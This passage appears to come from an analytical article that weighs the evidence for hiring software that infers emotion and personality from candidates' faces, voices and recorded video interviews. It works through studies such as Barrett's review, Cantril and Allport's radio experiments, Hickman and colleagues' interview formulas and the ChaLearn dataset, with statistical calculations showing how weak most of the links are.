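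These experiments also test how viewers interpret posed expressions, not what faces do when people feel an emotion. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that researchers have often confused the two.

### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and colleagues reviewed studies of how people's faces move during emotions. They distinguish the chance that an angry person scowls from the chance that a scowling person is angry. Most of the research measures the first, but software that reads emotions depends on the second.

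Angry people usually don't make the facial expression predicted for anger. They may instead cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. Barrett and colleagues cite a summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. For anger, Barrett puts the figure at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and later estimates are nearer 35%.

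People also scowl when they are concentrating, confused or suffering from stomach ache. Nobody knows how often, because most studies do not report how frequently a movement occurs without the emotion. This gap matters a great deal for an employer. If a candidate is angry for a share a of the interview, and scowls with probability s when angry and f when not, then the chance that a given scowl means anger is

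as/(as + (1 − a)f).

Suppose a candidate is angry 2% of the time. She scowls 30% of the time when she is angry and, because the questions are hard, 5% of the time when she is not. Only 11% of her scowling would happen while she was angry. If she scowled 1% of the time when not angry, the figure would still be only 38%.

Smiling depends heavily on social interaction. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, 8 of 55 winners showed a Duchenne smile in one study and 25 of 119 did in the other. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did.

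Culture also affects how people interpret faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman assigned to fear as a threat. Barrett also describes a study that used emotion words in six languages to collect more than 7 million pictures of faces from the internet. Only 35 combinations of facial movements appeared in all six searches, and none matched the standard expressions. Pictures that people post online are a poor sample of daily life, but the posed faces behind most of the older evidence are a worse one.

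Barrett and colleagues conclude that the standard expressions are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring someone's emotional state from the face alone, though they do not claim that facial movements are meaningless.

### The case for basic emotions

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) reached a similar conclusion in a newer meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*. The average effect size for emotions occurring with their full predicted expressions was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30.

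Defenders drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) reports that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology. This is a good argument that emotions and faces are linked, but with a correlation of 0.30, a prediction of whether an individual is above or below the median would be right only 60% of the time.

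The defenders also objected that the meta-analysis left out studies that follow the same person through several emotions. People differ in how much they move their faces, so comparing one person's expressions across emotions should give clearer results. An interview program would need a record of how the candidate's face usually moves, and a few minutes of video of a nervous candidate would be a poor one.

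Other defenders have revised the theory. In *Keltner and Cordaro vs. Fridlund vs. Russell*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they include the voice, gaze, posture and touch among the signals of emotion. This version is more plausible than a simple list of six facial expressions, but it gives less support to software that relies only on the face.

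Larger studies have also found patterns beyond the six. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) shares the abstract of a study in which Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to classify expressions in about 6 million videos. Barrett objects that the network learned from labels supplied by English speakers in India, and that nobody knew what the people in the videos felt. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) largely addresses the second objection, because participants reported their own feelings. The researchers analyzed 45,231 recorded reactions to videos and found that facial movements could predict at least 12 dimensions of emotional experience.

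Faces carry more information about feelings than the six standard expressions capture, and some of it may be too subtle to see. Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025), in *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, measured smiles in three dimensions and found that spontaneous ones were smaller and slower than posed ones. According to *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (2025), current programs typically classify 50% to 70% of spontaneous expressions correctly, while people classify 15% to 65% correctly. An employer could expect such a program to do better than guessing but still misread many candidates.

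### Micro-expressions

Ekman also studied the "micro-expressions" that PMaps advertises. He and Friesen proposed that an emotion a person is trying to hide can still show on the face for 1/25 to 1/5 of a second, too briefly for most people to notice.

Micro-expressions exist, but they are rare. In 2008 the psychologists Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed 41 people pleasant, sad, frightening and disgusting pictures, and asked them to respond with either genuine or false expressions. The researchers coded 697 expressions frame by frame and found 14 micro-expressions, none of which involved the whole face. Longer signs of an emotion that did not match the intended expression were much more common. Learning to spot micro-expressions also seems to be of little use. Sarah Jordan and colleagues (2019) tested a training program that Ekman had developed, and found that people who took it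 were no better at detecting lies than people who did not.

Software could in principle detect micro-expressions better than human observers, but not easily with a webcam. At 25 frames a second, the shortest micro-expressions last for a single frame, and some research databases were recorded at 200 frames a second. Even a correct detection would show only that the candidate had briefly hidden a feeling. Most employers would want candidates to do that in some situations, for example by smiling politely at a tedious question.

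### From a moment to a trait

If software could establish beyond doubt that a candidate was nervous two minutes into an interview, this would be some evidence about her personality, because people high in neuroticism are nervous more often. But interviews make most people nervous, and how nervous they are also depends on how badly they need the job, how they slept and how many interviews they have had. Some candidates who are calm in almost every other situation dread being filmed.

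Traits are averages over many occasions, as Mischel's critics replied, and an interview is only one. If people's nervousness on one occasion correlates at c with their nervousness on another, then their average over k occasions correlates with their long-run average at

√(kc/(1 + (k − 1)c)).

When c is 0.2, nervousness on one occasion correlates at 0.45 with a person's usual nervousness, and the average over twenty occasions correlates at 0.91. A longer video of the same interview would measure that day's nervousness more precisely but would not raise the 0.45. If facial movement correlates with the feeling at 0.30, as in the meta-analysis, and is related to usual nervousness only through that feeling, its correlation with usual nervousness is 0.30 × 0.45, or about 0.13.

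Smiles have received the most attention as signs of a lasting disposition. In 2021 Kennon Sheldon and colleagues argued that Duchenne smiles reliably signal a person's long-term good mood as well as present happiness. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examined the studies Sheldon's team cited and judged most of the findings inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread.

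Software can also try to infer personality from facial movements without first inferring emotion. Extraverts might smile more in company out of habit, whatever they feel, and a program trained on personality questionnaires could learn this pattern. Direct tests are needed to show whether such a program works.

### A test on 82 people

Cai and Liu (2022), in *Identifying Big Five personality traits based on facial behavior analysis*, ran a small test of this kind. They filmed volunteers in China who talked for at least a minute and a half about themselves, their work and their plans, and then filled in a Big Five questionnaire. They excluded six people with extreme measurements, which left 82. They tracked 70 points on each face through 30 seconds of video and measured how far each point moved from frame to frame. The measurements mix smiles with speech and head turns because they did not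 code action units.

The researchers first calculated 280 measures of movement for each person and correlated each measure with the five traits, for 1,400 correlations in total. If movement were unrelated to personality, about 70 of these would pass the usual test of significance by chance, but only eight did. All eight linked greater movement along the jaw and chin with lower agreeableness. Because neighbouring points on a jaw move together, these eight correlations amount to roughly one finding.

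Cai and Liu then calculated 4,200 measurements per person, condensed them to sets of 25 or 30, and tried five learning algorithms on each set. They trained each algorithm on two-thirds of the volunteers and used it to predict the scores of the rest, in rotation. The simplest algorithm's predictions had correlations with the questionnaire scores from -0.01 to 0.18. CatBoost, the best algorithm overall, reached 0.37 to 0.42 with 25 condensed measurements, and the abstract reports these figures.

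With 82 people, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.57, before any allowance for picking the best algorithm. Picking the best inflates the result, because the top algorithm has usually also benefited from chance. If ten algorithms had no predictive value and their errors were independent, their correlations would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the highest would average 0.17. Choosing among the ten published combinations therefore cannot explain 0.40 by itself.

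However, researchers make many other choices, such as the length of the video and each algorithm's internal settings, and Cai and Liu do not report how they chose those settings. The best of a thousand worthless programs would average 0.36. Nothing in the paper shows a search on that scale, but CatBoost's correlations for the five traits are oddly uniform. They lie within about 0.05 of one another, although chance would normally spread them over about 0.2 in a sample of this size, even if the program worked equally well for every trait.

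The paper also contradicts itself on whether the group had 55 men and 27 women or the reverse. The sex ratio matters because women on average score higher for neuroticism and agreeableness and have smaller faces, so a program could gain some accuracy by detecting sex.

Cai and Liu report high reliability, from 0.76 to 0.96. They calculated it by training one program on the odd-numbered frames of each video and another on the even-numbered frames, then comparing the scores. Neighbouring frames are a twenty-fifth of a second apart, so both programs were trained on almost the same movements. A convincing test would use a program fixed in advance on several hundred new people, filmed on two different days.

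### A candidate who hardly smiles

An applicant for a sales job might smile much less than average in her recorded interview, by 1.5 standard deviations. If smiling correlates at 0.2 with extraversion, the best estimate from her smiles is that she is 0.3 standard deviations less extraverted than average. She would still have a 38% chance of being more extraverted than the average applicant.

She may be nervous, or she may come from a place where people smile less at strangers or show their feelings less strongly. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that many facial movements differ in intensity between Japan and Western countries, although they accompany similar feelings. She may also be reading from notes beside the camera. Concentrating on them keeps her eyes on the text and may lower her brows, a movement (action unit 4) that is part of the standard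 expression of anger. Some disabilities also limit facial movement.

The recorded format makes this worse. The judo winners smiled mainly when they had an audience, and this applicant is alone with a webcam. A human interviewer could put her at ease or notice the notes, but a program that receives only the strengths of her action units cannot tell these explanations apart.

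## What the sound of a voice says about personality

A recorded interview captures a candidate's voice as well as her face, and physiognomists had rules for both. The *Physiognomonica* again argues from animals, claiming that a deep, full voice like a lion's shows courage and a high, slack one like a deer's shows cowardice. To test such rules, psychologists needed many listeners who could hear a speaker but had never met or seen him, and radio supplied them in the 1920s.

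### Judging strangers on the radio

Thomas Hatherley Pear, a psychologist at Manchester, had nine people speak on the BBC and collected more than 4,000 listeners' judgements of them, which he discussed in *Voice and Personality* (1931). According to Cantril and Allport (1935), in *The Psychology of Radio*, listeners recognised each speaker's sex, except that of an eleven-year-old child. They estimated ages fairly well and sometimes named an occupation with surprising precision. But Pear let listeners write whatever they liked, so nobody can work out how often they would have been right by guessing. Radio Record's *Novel Competition* (1931) nevertheless told readers in New Zealand that the answers were "said to have proved" that the voice alone indicates character.

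Hadley Cantril and Gordon Allport designed their own experiments at Harvard, first published in 1934, so that they could compare the results with chance. In each of the ten main experiments, three men read the same passage, such as one by Dickens or Lewis Carroll, over a loudspeaker or a Boston radio station. Listeners then matched the three voices to three descriptions, such as "very ascendant" (domineering), "slightly ascendant" and "very submissive". A listener who guessed would be right a third of the time. The researchers had established the facts about the speakers beforehand, using questionnaires for the personality traits. In all, 24 speakers and 655 listeners took part.

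In their final count, 45% of the results were clearly better than chance and 9% were clearly worse. Elsewhere in the book they put the first figure at 39%. If the listeners had guessed independently, fewer than 1% of the results would have differed so much from chance in either direction. The clear failures also show that the listeners shared beliefs about how certain kinds of people sound, because people guessing independently would rarely make the same mistake.

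The listeners' beliefs probably did reflect something real about the speakers. If listeners matched three voices to three descriptions using a shared stereotype unrelated to the truth, they would get all three wrong twice as often as all three right, because two of the six possible matchings are entirely wrong and only one is entirely right. Cantril and Allport found about five times as many clear successes as clear failures. However, the evidence is thinner than 655 listeners might suggest, since it rests on 24 speakers whom the researchers had picked for variety, and the first two experiments used the same three men.

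Extraversion was among the traits that listeners matched best to voices. They did very well in four experiments because the extraverts happened to have loud, carefree voices and the introverts gentle ones. In other experiments the voices misled them. A submissive professor sounded domineering because he had cultivated a commanding voice for the classroom. American listeners took a psychologist from South Africa for a professor of English because his accent sounded English to them. In another experiment, 71% of listeners correctly picked out the artist, but most of them also wrongly thought he was markedly submissive and had a light complexion.

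Cantril and Allport concluded that listeners agreed with one another more than they were right, as Cleeton and Knight had found with strangers who judged students on a platform. *Big Five Personality Perceptions from Voices and Faces* describes a modern version of the test, in which listeners tried to tell a blend of five voices whose speakers scored high on a trait from a blend of five whose speakers scored low. Listeners could do this for all of the Big Five when the scores came from other listeners' impressions. When the scores came from the speakers' self-reports, listeners beat chance only for extraversion in women and neuroticism in men.

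### What software measures in a voice

Cantril and Allport refused to break the voice into its parts because they thought that correlating pitch with one quality and loudness with another was "foredoomed to failure". Software does correlate separate features of the voice with personal qualities, and most programs start from some version of the following measurements.

| Feature | What the software measures | What else changes it |
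|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Vibrations of the vocal folds per second | Sex, age, accent, tension, a cold |
| Loudness | Strength of the recorded sound | Distance from the microphone, recording settings |
| Speech rate | Syllables or words per second | Fluency in the language, tiredness, a hard question |
| Pauses | Number and length of silences | Thinking time, a second language, some brain diseases |
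| Jitter | Differences in duration between one vibration and the next | Hoarseness, illness, background noise |
| Shimmer | Differences in strength between one vibration and the next | Hoarseness, illness, background noise |

Loudness is especially hard to compare between candidates. In an open space, doubling the distance between mouth and microphone lowers the recorded level by about 6 decibels, and many video-call programs adjust the volume automatically. A quiet candidate close to her laptop can therefore sound louder than a loud one who leans back.

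Jitter is hard to measure accurately for a different reason. When a woman's vocal folds vibrate 200 times per second, each vibration lasts 5 milliseconds. If successive vibrations differ in length by 0.05 milliseconds on average, her jitter is 0.05/5, or 1%. A recording with 16,000 samples per second has one sample every 0.0625 milliseconds, so the software has to estimate a difference smaller than the gap between its data points, and a little noise can easily disturb the result.

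Some of these measurements reveal a speaker's fatigue or health quite well. *Feasibility of Big Data Analytics to Assess Personality Based on Voice Analysis* (Rubio, Aguado and colleagues, 2024) cites research on astronaut training in which voice features estimated mental fatigue with correlations above 0.69, and other work that detected signs of Alzheimer's disease from silences and word length. A program that infers personality from the same features has to separate it from much stronger signals of tiredness and health.

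### One sentence in two voices

Suppose Nadia and Ruth both apply for an accounts job, and both say, "I check every invoice twice before I send it." Nadia speaks at five syllables per second. Ruth, who has a cold and is speaking her third language, hesitates before "invoice" and averages three syllables per second, in a lower and rougher voice. Their transcripts are identical, so a program that reads only the text must give them the same score. A program that uses only the sound can score them differently, but the difference comes from Ruth's cold and from her speaking a foreign language.

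Now suppose Nadia says instead, "I often forget to send invoices for weeks." This sentence also has twelve syllables, and she says it at the same pace and pitch. The transcript points to low conscientiousness, but the sound has hardly changed, so a program that uses only the sound will give her much the same score as before.

Human listeners also form impressions that don't depend on the words. *Judgements of a speaker’s personality are correlated across differing content* cites an experiment in which people heard speakers pronounce single vowels. The listeners rated a speaker's trustworthiness similarly whichever vowel they heard.

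Cantril and Allport gave every speaker the same text to separate the effects of voice and words. Job interviews lack this control because candidates choose their own words, and hard questions lengthen their pauses. Some newer systems replace measures of pitch and pauses with the internal numbers of a speech foundation model, a large network trained on thousands of hours of recordings. The network has learned the sounds that make up words, so these numbers can reflect part of what the candidate said, as well as her accent and background noise. To show that tone of voice contributes anything, a developer would have to test the system on people who all read the same text.

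### A search through 1,941 features

Rubio and colleagues wanted to know whether voice analysis could work in personnel selection. They recorded interviews of about seven minutes with 100 women, mostly psychology students, in an office with ordinary equipment. An interviewer asked about their interests, choice of subject and career plans. Each woman filled in a Big Five questionnaire, a friend or relative rated her as low, medium or high on each trait, and an expert rated her from the video.

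This is a more realistic setting than reading Dickens aloud, and comparing three measures of personality is good practice. The analysis is much weaker, because the researchers calculated 1,941 features for each voice, correlated every feature with each trait, and reported the highest correlation for each. In their first sample, of 78 women, the best correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.30 for conscientiousness to 0.47 for extraversion.

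Picking the strongest of many correlations inflates the result, as does picking the best of many algorithms in Cai and Liu's case. If the features were unrelated to personality and independent of one another, the strongest of 1,941 chance correlations would average about 0.40 among 78 people. Four of the five published figures fall below that. Many features overlap, which lowers the chance figure somewhat, but only the result for extraversion stands out at all.

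The second sample confirms the suspicion. It had 44 women, and the same calculation gives an average of about 0.52 for the best chance correlation. The published figures run from 0.46 to 0.53. Correlations that grow when the sample shrinks are what we would expect from chance. The best features in the second sample also differed from those in the first, and the researchers could not find even a family resemblance between them. They point out that they used a different microphone for each sample, which might explain some of the mismatch but would be bad news for a tool that has to work on every candidate's laptop. (The two samples add up to 122 women, although the paper gives the total as 100.)

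Rubio and colleagues also trained a program to sort the women into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter on each trait. It matched their self-reports 43% to 53% of the time, while putting everyone in the middle group would have been right 50% of the time. It did worst on conscientiousness, where it recognised only about 4% of the women who scored high. It matched the expert's ratings more often, 53% to 60% of the time, but the expert had based those ratings on the same interviews. These results give an employer no reason to use the approach, although the researchers call it promising.

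In a more encouraging 2022 study by Zachariah Marrero and colleagues, vocal features accounted for about 10% of the variation in self-reported traits, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32. That is in the same range as the correlations from photographs, and it raises similar doubts because voices also reveal sex and age.

### Pitch in 2,217 people

A large sample and a short list of predictions made in advance avoid most of these problems. *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?* (Stern, Schild and colleagues, 2021) combined eleven datasets from Germany, Scotland, the United States and Canada, with 2,217 people aged 18 to 56. Some read a passage, some counted to ten or pronounced vowels, and some described their own strengths. The researchers registered their predictions about pitch before the analysis and adjusted for sex and age. They had Big Five scores for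 1,433 people and dominance scores for 988.

The published estimates show how much a trait changes, in standard deviations, when pitch rises by one standard deviation. But that standard deviation of pitch was calculated for men and women together, and their voices hardly overlap in pitch. Sex alone correlates with pitch at 0.93, so pitch among people of the same sex varies by only √(1 − 0.93²), or about 0.37, of that standard deviation. The last column of the table multiplies the published estimates by 0.37, which gives a better idea of how much an employer can learn from pitch when comparing two women or two men.

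| Self-reported trait | Published estimate | 95% interval | Approximate effect within one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | -0.27 | -0.45 to -0.08 | -0.10 |
| Extraversion | -0.23 | -0.38 to -0.08 | -0.08 |
| Openness | -0.17 | -0.32 to -0.01 | -0.06 |
| Neuroticism | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | -0.12 to 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | -0.02 | -0.17 to 0.13 | -0.01 |

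People with deeper voices described themselves as somewhat more dominant and extraverted. The researchers considered the results for openness and neuroticism inconclusive, and they found no convincing link with agreeableness or conscientiousness. The *Physiognomonica* was therefore not entirely wrong to link deep voices with bravery, if people who call themselves dominant are also brave. But the effect is tiny. With a correlation of 0.08, someone whose voice is deeper than that of most people of the same sex has a 53% chance of being more extraverted than most. The simple correlations, adjusted only for sex, are even smaller, at -0.06 for extraversion and -0.04 for dominance.

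Without the adjustment for sex, the correlation between pitch and extraversion is 0.06 instead of -0.06, because women in these samples had higher voices and reported more extraversion. A program that used raw pitch would therefore tend to rate people with higher voices as more extraverted, and so rate women above men, even though within each sex people with deeper voices are slightly more extraverted. The software can use pitch correctly only if it is given the candidate's sex or estimates it.

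Listeners may also be wrong about whether a vocal trait signals more or less of a personality trait. *Acoustic correlates of perceived personality from Korean utterances* cites research finding that people hear higher, louder and faster voices as more extraverted. A high voice could therefore raise a candidate's extraversion score in a program trained on listeners' ratings but lower it in one trained on questionnaires.

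A deep voice may still help a career. Stern and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which chief executives with deeper voices ran larger companies, earned more and kept their jobs longer. Boards may simply prefer leaders who sound authoritative, as voters preferred Senate candidates who looked competent.

### Extraversion in conversation

Counting to ten is unlike most speech at work, so Ostermann, Stern and Penke (2025), in *Does pitch make for an extraverted voice?*, looked for the same link in conversation. They put 448 people into small same-gender groups of strangers and gave each group ten minutes to agree on an answer to a moral dilemma. Each person wore a headset microphone and spoke for two minutes on average. To measure extraversion, the researchers averaged self-reports with ratings by friends and relatives, which is a stronger measure than self-reports alone.

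The link between extraversion and average pitch disappeared. The estimate was -0.04, and any true effect was probably too small for a listener to notice. The link did not reappear when Ostermann and colleagues adjusted for loudness, which might have hidden it because extraverts speak up in a group and raising the voice tends to raise its pitch. People who varied their pitch more did score slightly higher on extraversion, with estimates of 0.10 and 0.12 for two measures of variation. Some measures of loudness were also linked to extraversion, with estimates of 0.07 to 0.09, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

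Extraversion is the only Big Five trait with reasonably consistent evidence of a link to the sound of the voice. Cantril and Allport's listeners recognised it in loud, carefree voices, and ninety years later measurements of recorded voices showed a weak version of the same pattern. The link is too weak for judging individuals. At a correlation of 0.12, a candidate with a livelier voice than most has a 54% chance of being more extraverted than most. There is no good evidence that the sound of a voice alone reveals anything about conscientiousness.

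Even the small effect of loudness may be hard to use in hiring. To compare how loudly people spoke, Ostermann and colleagues had to keep the microphones at a constant distance from the mouth and correct for differences between recording channels. An employer can't do either with videos recorded on several hundred laptops. People who know the candidate are a much better source of information. In Rubio and colleagues' study, a friend or relative rated each woman's extraversion as low, medium or high, and these ratings agreed with the women's own questionnaires at 0.51.

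## Automated video interviews and what their scores measure

An automated video interview gives software a candidate's words, voice and face, and the software might be able to judge personality by combining them even where each is too weak alone. Developers train the software on recordings of people whose personality someone has already scored. It learns to reproduce these scores, called labels, so what its own scores mean depends largely on who supplied the labels.

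### How developers train a scoring program

The first step is to record interviews. Hickman and colleagues used mock interviews with 1,073 people in three samples. In the first, 324 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, talked about either a personal experience or their dream job and a setback. In the second, 432 students introduced themselves and described times when they had led others or worked well in a team. In the third, 317 students answered five questions, each designed to bring out one of the Big Five traits. Technical faults made another 44 recordings from this sample, about one in eight, unusable.

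Software then turns each recording into measurements of words, voice and facial movement. Hickman and colleagues dropped any word or two-word phrase that occurred in fewer than 2% of the interviews, because a phrase used by only three people provides little data for fitting a formula.

Hickman and colleagues collected two kinds of labels. Most of the participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire about themselves. After an hour or two of training, other people watched the recordings and rated every participant on a ten-item questionnaire. Three doctoral students rated the first sample, and at least four undergraduates rated each person in the others. The researchers call these raters interviewers, although they never spoke to the candidates.

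The fourth step is to fit a formula that turns the measurements into something close to the labels. With a great many measurements and only a few hundred people, an ordinary formula would match accidents in the data. Hickman and colleagues therefore used a method called elastic net, which chooses the weights β that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ[αΣ|βⱼ| + (1 − α)Σβⱼ²/2].

Here yᵢ is a person's label and ŷᵢ is the formula's estimate. The first sum is the error, and the rest is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. λ controls the penalty's strength. When α is near 1, the penalty removes many measurements by setting their weights to zero, and when α is near 0, it only shrinks the weights.

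Finally, developers test the formula on people it was not fitted to. Hickman and colleagues split each sample into ten parts, fitted the formula to nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. They chose λ and α using only the nine parts, so the people in the test had no influence on the formula. In a harder test, they applied the formulas from each sample to the other two, where people had answered different questions. Some vendors let employers write their own questions, so their products need to pass this kind of test. In an earlier study, a personality program trained on Twitter posts failed when some of the same researchers applied it to interview transcripts.

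### The ChaLearn clips

Developers can avoid most of this work by using a public dataset. A popular one comes from ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine-learning contests. It contains 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds each, cut from some 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018, *Explaining First Impressions*). About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers compared the clips in pairs. They chose which person seemed friendlier, more authentic, better organised, more comfortable and more imaginative, and which they would rather invite to a job interview. A single pair of adjectives stood for each trait, such as "organized (vs. sloppy)" for conscientiousness.

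A statistical model converted the choices into scores. It looks for a score s for each clip such that workers choose clip i over clip j with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

On this scale, workers would choose a clip over one scoring a point lower 73% of the time. Each clip appeared in about 64 comparisons, enough to give a fairly stable picture of the impression it makes on people. But the workers had never met the speakers, and the speakers did not fill in a questionnaire, so a program trained on these labels estimates apparent personality.

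The five trait scores seem to largely reflect one general impression. Together they account for 91% of the variation in the interview scores, even though the workers answered a separate question about whom to invite. Malik, Dhillon and colleagues (2022), in *I am empathetic and dutiful, and so will make a good salesman*, looked for words associated with good and bad impressions in about 5,000 of the clips. People who said "healthy" or "diet" tended to seem conscientious, and people who swore did not. A program that predicts these impressions could mark a candidate down for swearing even if she reliably meets deadlines.

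In 2017 ChaLearn held a contest to predict the interview scores. It measured accuracy as one minus the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the OCEAN-AI example. The winning program reached 92%. Giving every clip the average score would have reached 88%, and one of the four ranked teams did worse than that baseline. The winner's average error was 0.079, a third lower than the baseline's 0.118. When its developers considered only whether a clip was above or below average, their system was right 77% of the time.

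Even these results may overstate how well the programs would score people who were not in the training data, as an employer would need, because 84% of the test clips came from a video that had also supplied a training clip. The interview scores of clips from the same video typically differ from their average by only about 0.06. A program that recognised the speaker and repeated the score of a training clip would have an average error of roughly 0.07 to 0.09, similar to the winner's. There is no evidence that the winning program worked this way, but the contest could not rule it out.

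### Viewers' ratings or questionnaires

Hickman and colleagues had both viewers' ratings and self-reports for most of the same people, so they could compare the two as training labels. Formulas trained on viewers' ratings produced estimates that correlated with the ratings of new people from the same sample at about 0.4 on average, while the estimates from formulas trained on self-reports correlated with self-reports at only about 0.1.

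With different people and different questions, the average correlations fell slightly, to 0.37 for viewers' ratings and 0.07 for self-reports. At those levels, people with above-median scores also have above-median ratings from viewers 62% of the time, but above-median self-reports only 52% of the time. The small drop for viewers' ratings suggests that employers can change the questions without ruining the scores, which is encouraging for vendors.

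The difference between the two labels arises because the viewers and the software worked from the same few minutes of video, while people who describe themselves draw on years of experience that the camera did not record. The viewers' ratings also correlated only modestly with self-reports, from 0.09 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for extraversion, with an average of 0.21 across the five traits. So the formulas trained on self-reports did worse than untrained or lightly trained people who watched the videos.

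They also did worse than Kachur and colleagues' network, which reached 0.24 from photographs alone. A video should contain at least as much information as a photograph, so sample size probably matters. Kachur and colleagues trained their network on more than 11,000 volunteers, while Hickman and colleagues had between 170 and 382 self-reports per sample. Larger samples might improve the results, as Hickman and colleagues acknowledge, but would also make it easier for a program to pick up age, sex and other confounds.

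The results behind these averages differ greatly between traits. The next table shows them for the formulas trained on viewers' ratings. The third column gives the correlation between scores from two interviews when the same formula scored both. For the fourth column, a formula from another sample scored the second interview.

| Trait | Agreement with viewers, same sample | Retest, same formula | Retest, different formulas | Share of weight on words |
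|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 54% |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 87% |
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 87% |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 80% |

The same formula's scores correlated at 0.50 between interviews, on average. The fourth column is closer to the case of a candidate who applies to two firms that use different products. Her extraversion scores would probably be similar, but one firm's score for her emotional stability would be almost useless for predicting the other's.

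The formulas trained on self-reports had a similar average retest correlation, 0.46, but for emotional stability it was much higher, at 0.76. Yet in new samples, the emotional stability scores correlated with people's own reports at only about 0.10. The formulas were therefore consistently measuring mostly something other than emotional stability. It may be a voice feature that differs between men and women, since women on average describe themselves as less emotionally stable.

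Hickman and colleagues compare their formulas with human raters and find that some do at least as well as a single rater. Their standard is too easy. They use the agreement between one rater and another, which averaged 0.46 in the first sample, but they compare the formulas with the average of several raters, which is less noisy. If two raters correlate at ρ, one rater should correlate with the average of k others at

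ρ√(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With three raters and a ρ of 0.46, this gives 0.57, well above the formulas' average of 0.41 in that sample. For extraversion, the same calculation gives about 0.63, and the formulas averaged 0.65 across the three samples. These results support the claim that software can replace a human viewer for extraversion, but not for personality in general.

### Which signals the formulas used

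Extraversion was also the only trait for which words did not get the most weight. The voice got 38%, words 34% and the face 28%. In all three samples, people scored higher on extraversion if they said more, spoke louder and faster, and varied how strongly they smiled. These are plausible signs of an outgoing person, and viewers can notice them without following an answer's argument.

For agreeableness, openness and emotional stability, words accounted for over 80% of the weight. Phrases containing "help" and "love" raised the agreeableness score, as did a voice without hoarseness. The stem of "creative" was among the strongest signs of openness. A stretched mouth with parted lips, which may be a sign of tension, slightly lowered the emotional stability score.

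These shares are only a rough guide. Hickman and colleagues added up the weights for each kind of measurement, and the software produces many more measurements of words than of smiles. They did not test how much accuracy the formulas would lose without the face or the voice. The shares can also vary greatly between samples. For extraversion, words received 17.5% of the weight in the first sample and 60% in the third, although the formulas agreed with viewers about equally well in both.

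The results for the ChaLearn clips are nearly the opposite of those for most of these formulas. Compared with guessing the average, a simple program that used only words reduced the error in predicting interview scores by 2%, a program that used sound reduced it by 18%, and one that used pictures by 22%. Adding words to sound and pictures barely helped. The clips contain about 37 words on average, from people talking about whatever they liked, while the interviews in Hickman's samples averaged between 404 and 951 words. When people say little, viewers have to judge them by how they look and sound.

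Some of that information lies outside the face. Malik and colleagues found that a person's eyes or body predicted impressions about as well as the whole face did. The winning ChaLearn team also used the first frame of each clip, including the background.

### Labels from trained psychologists

Zhang and colleagues designed AVI-Personality to provide better labels than quick impressions. At least three of its twelve raters scored each person, using scales that describe the behaviour for each score. They rated honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, each from an answer to a question about that trait. Applicants spoke for a minute or two per question and could not re-record their answers.

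The mean squared errors given in the opening section were 0.125 for the best program that used text, 0.161 for pictures, 0.190 for sound and 0.123 for all three. To interpret these figures, we need to compare them with the error from giving everyone the average rating, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that error.

In their results, two quite different visual networks, ViT-MAE and SigLIP2, have the same mean squared error as each other on each of the four traits, to three decimal places, with an average of 0.214. Both networks probably gave everybody nearly the same score, close to the average. If this inference is right, 0.214 is the variance of the ratings, and a program with mean squared error E explains a share 1 − E/0.214 of that variance.

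The best text program accounts for 42% of the variation in the psychologists' ratings (a correlation of roughly 0.64), the best visual program for 25% (roughly 0.50) and the best sound program for 11% (roughly 0.33). Combining the sources raises the share explained from 42% to 43%. Faces and voices therefore carry information about how trained observers will rate someone, but most of it seems to duplicate what the observers could learn from the words.

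The results are different when we look at one trait at a time. The table gives the lowest error that any program of each kind achieved.

| Trait | Probable error from guessing the average | Text | Sound | Pictures | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Extraversion | 0.268 | 0.149 | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Agreeableness | 0.219 | 0.059 | 0.204 | 0.182 | 0.136 |
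| Conscientiousness | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.132 | 0.093 |

Extraversion again stands out, because pictures did almost as well as text and the best combined program reduced the error by a quarter compared with text alone. For honesty-humility and agreeableness, the best text program beat every combined one. The exact figures are unreliable, because picking the best of several programs on the same 130 people exaggerates such differences. But Hickman and colleagues found the same contrast between extraversion and agreeableness using different people and methods.

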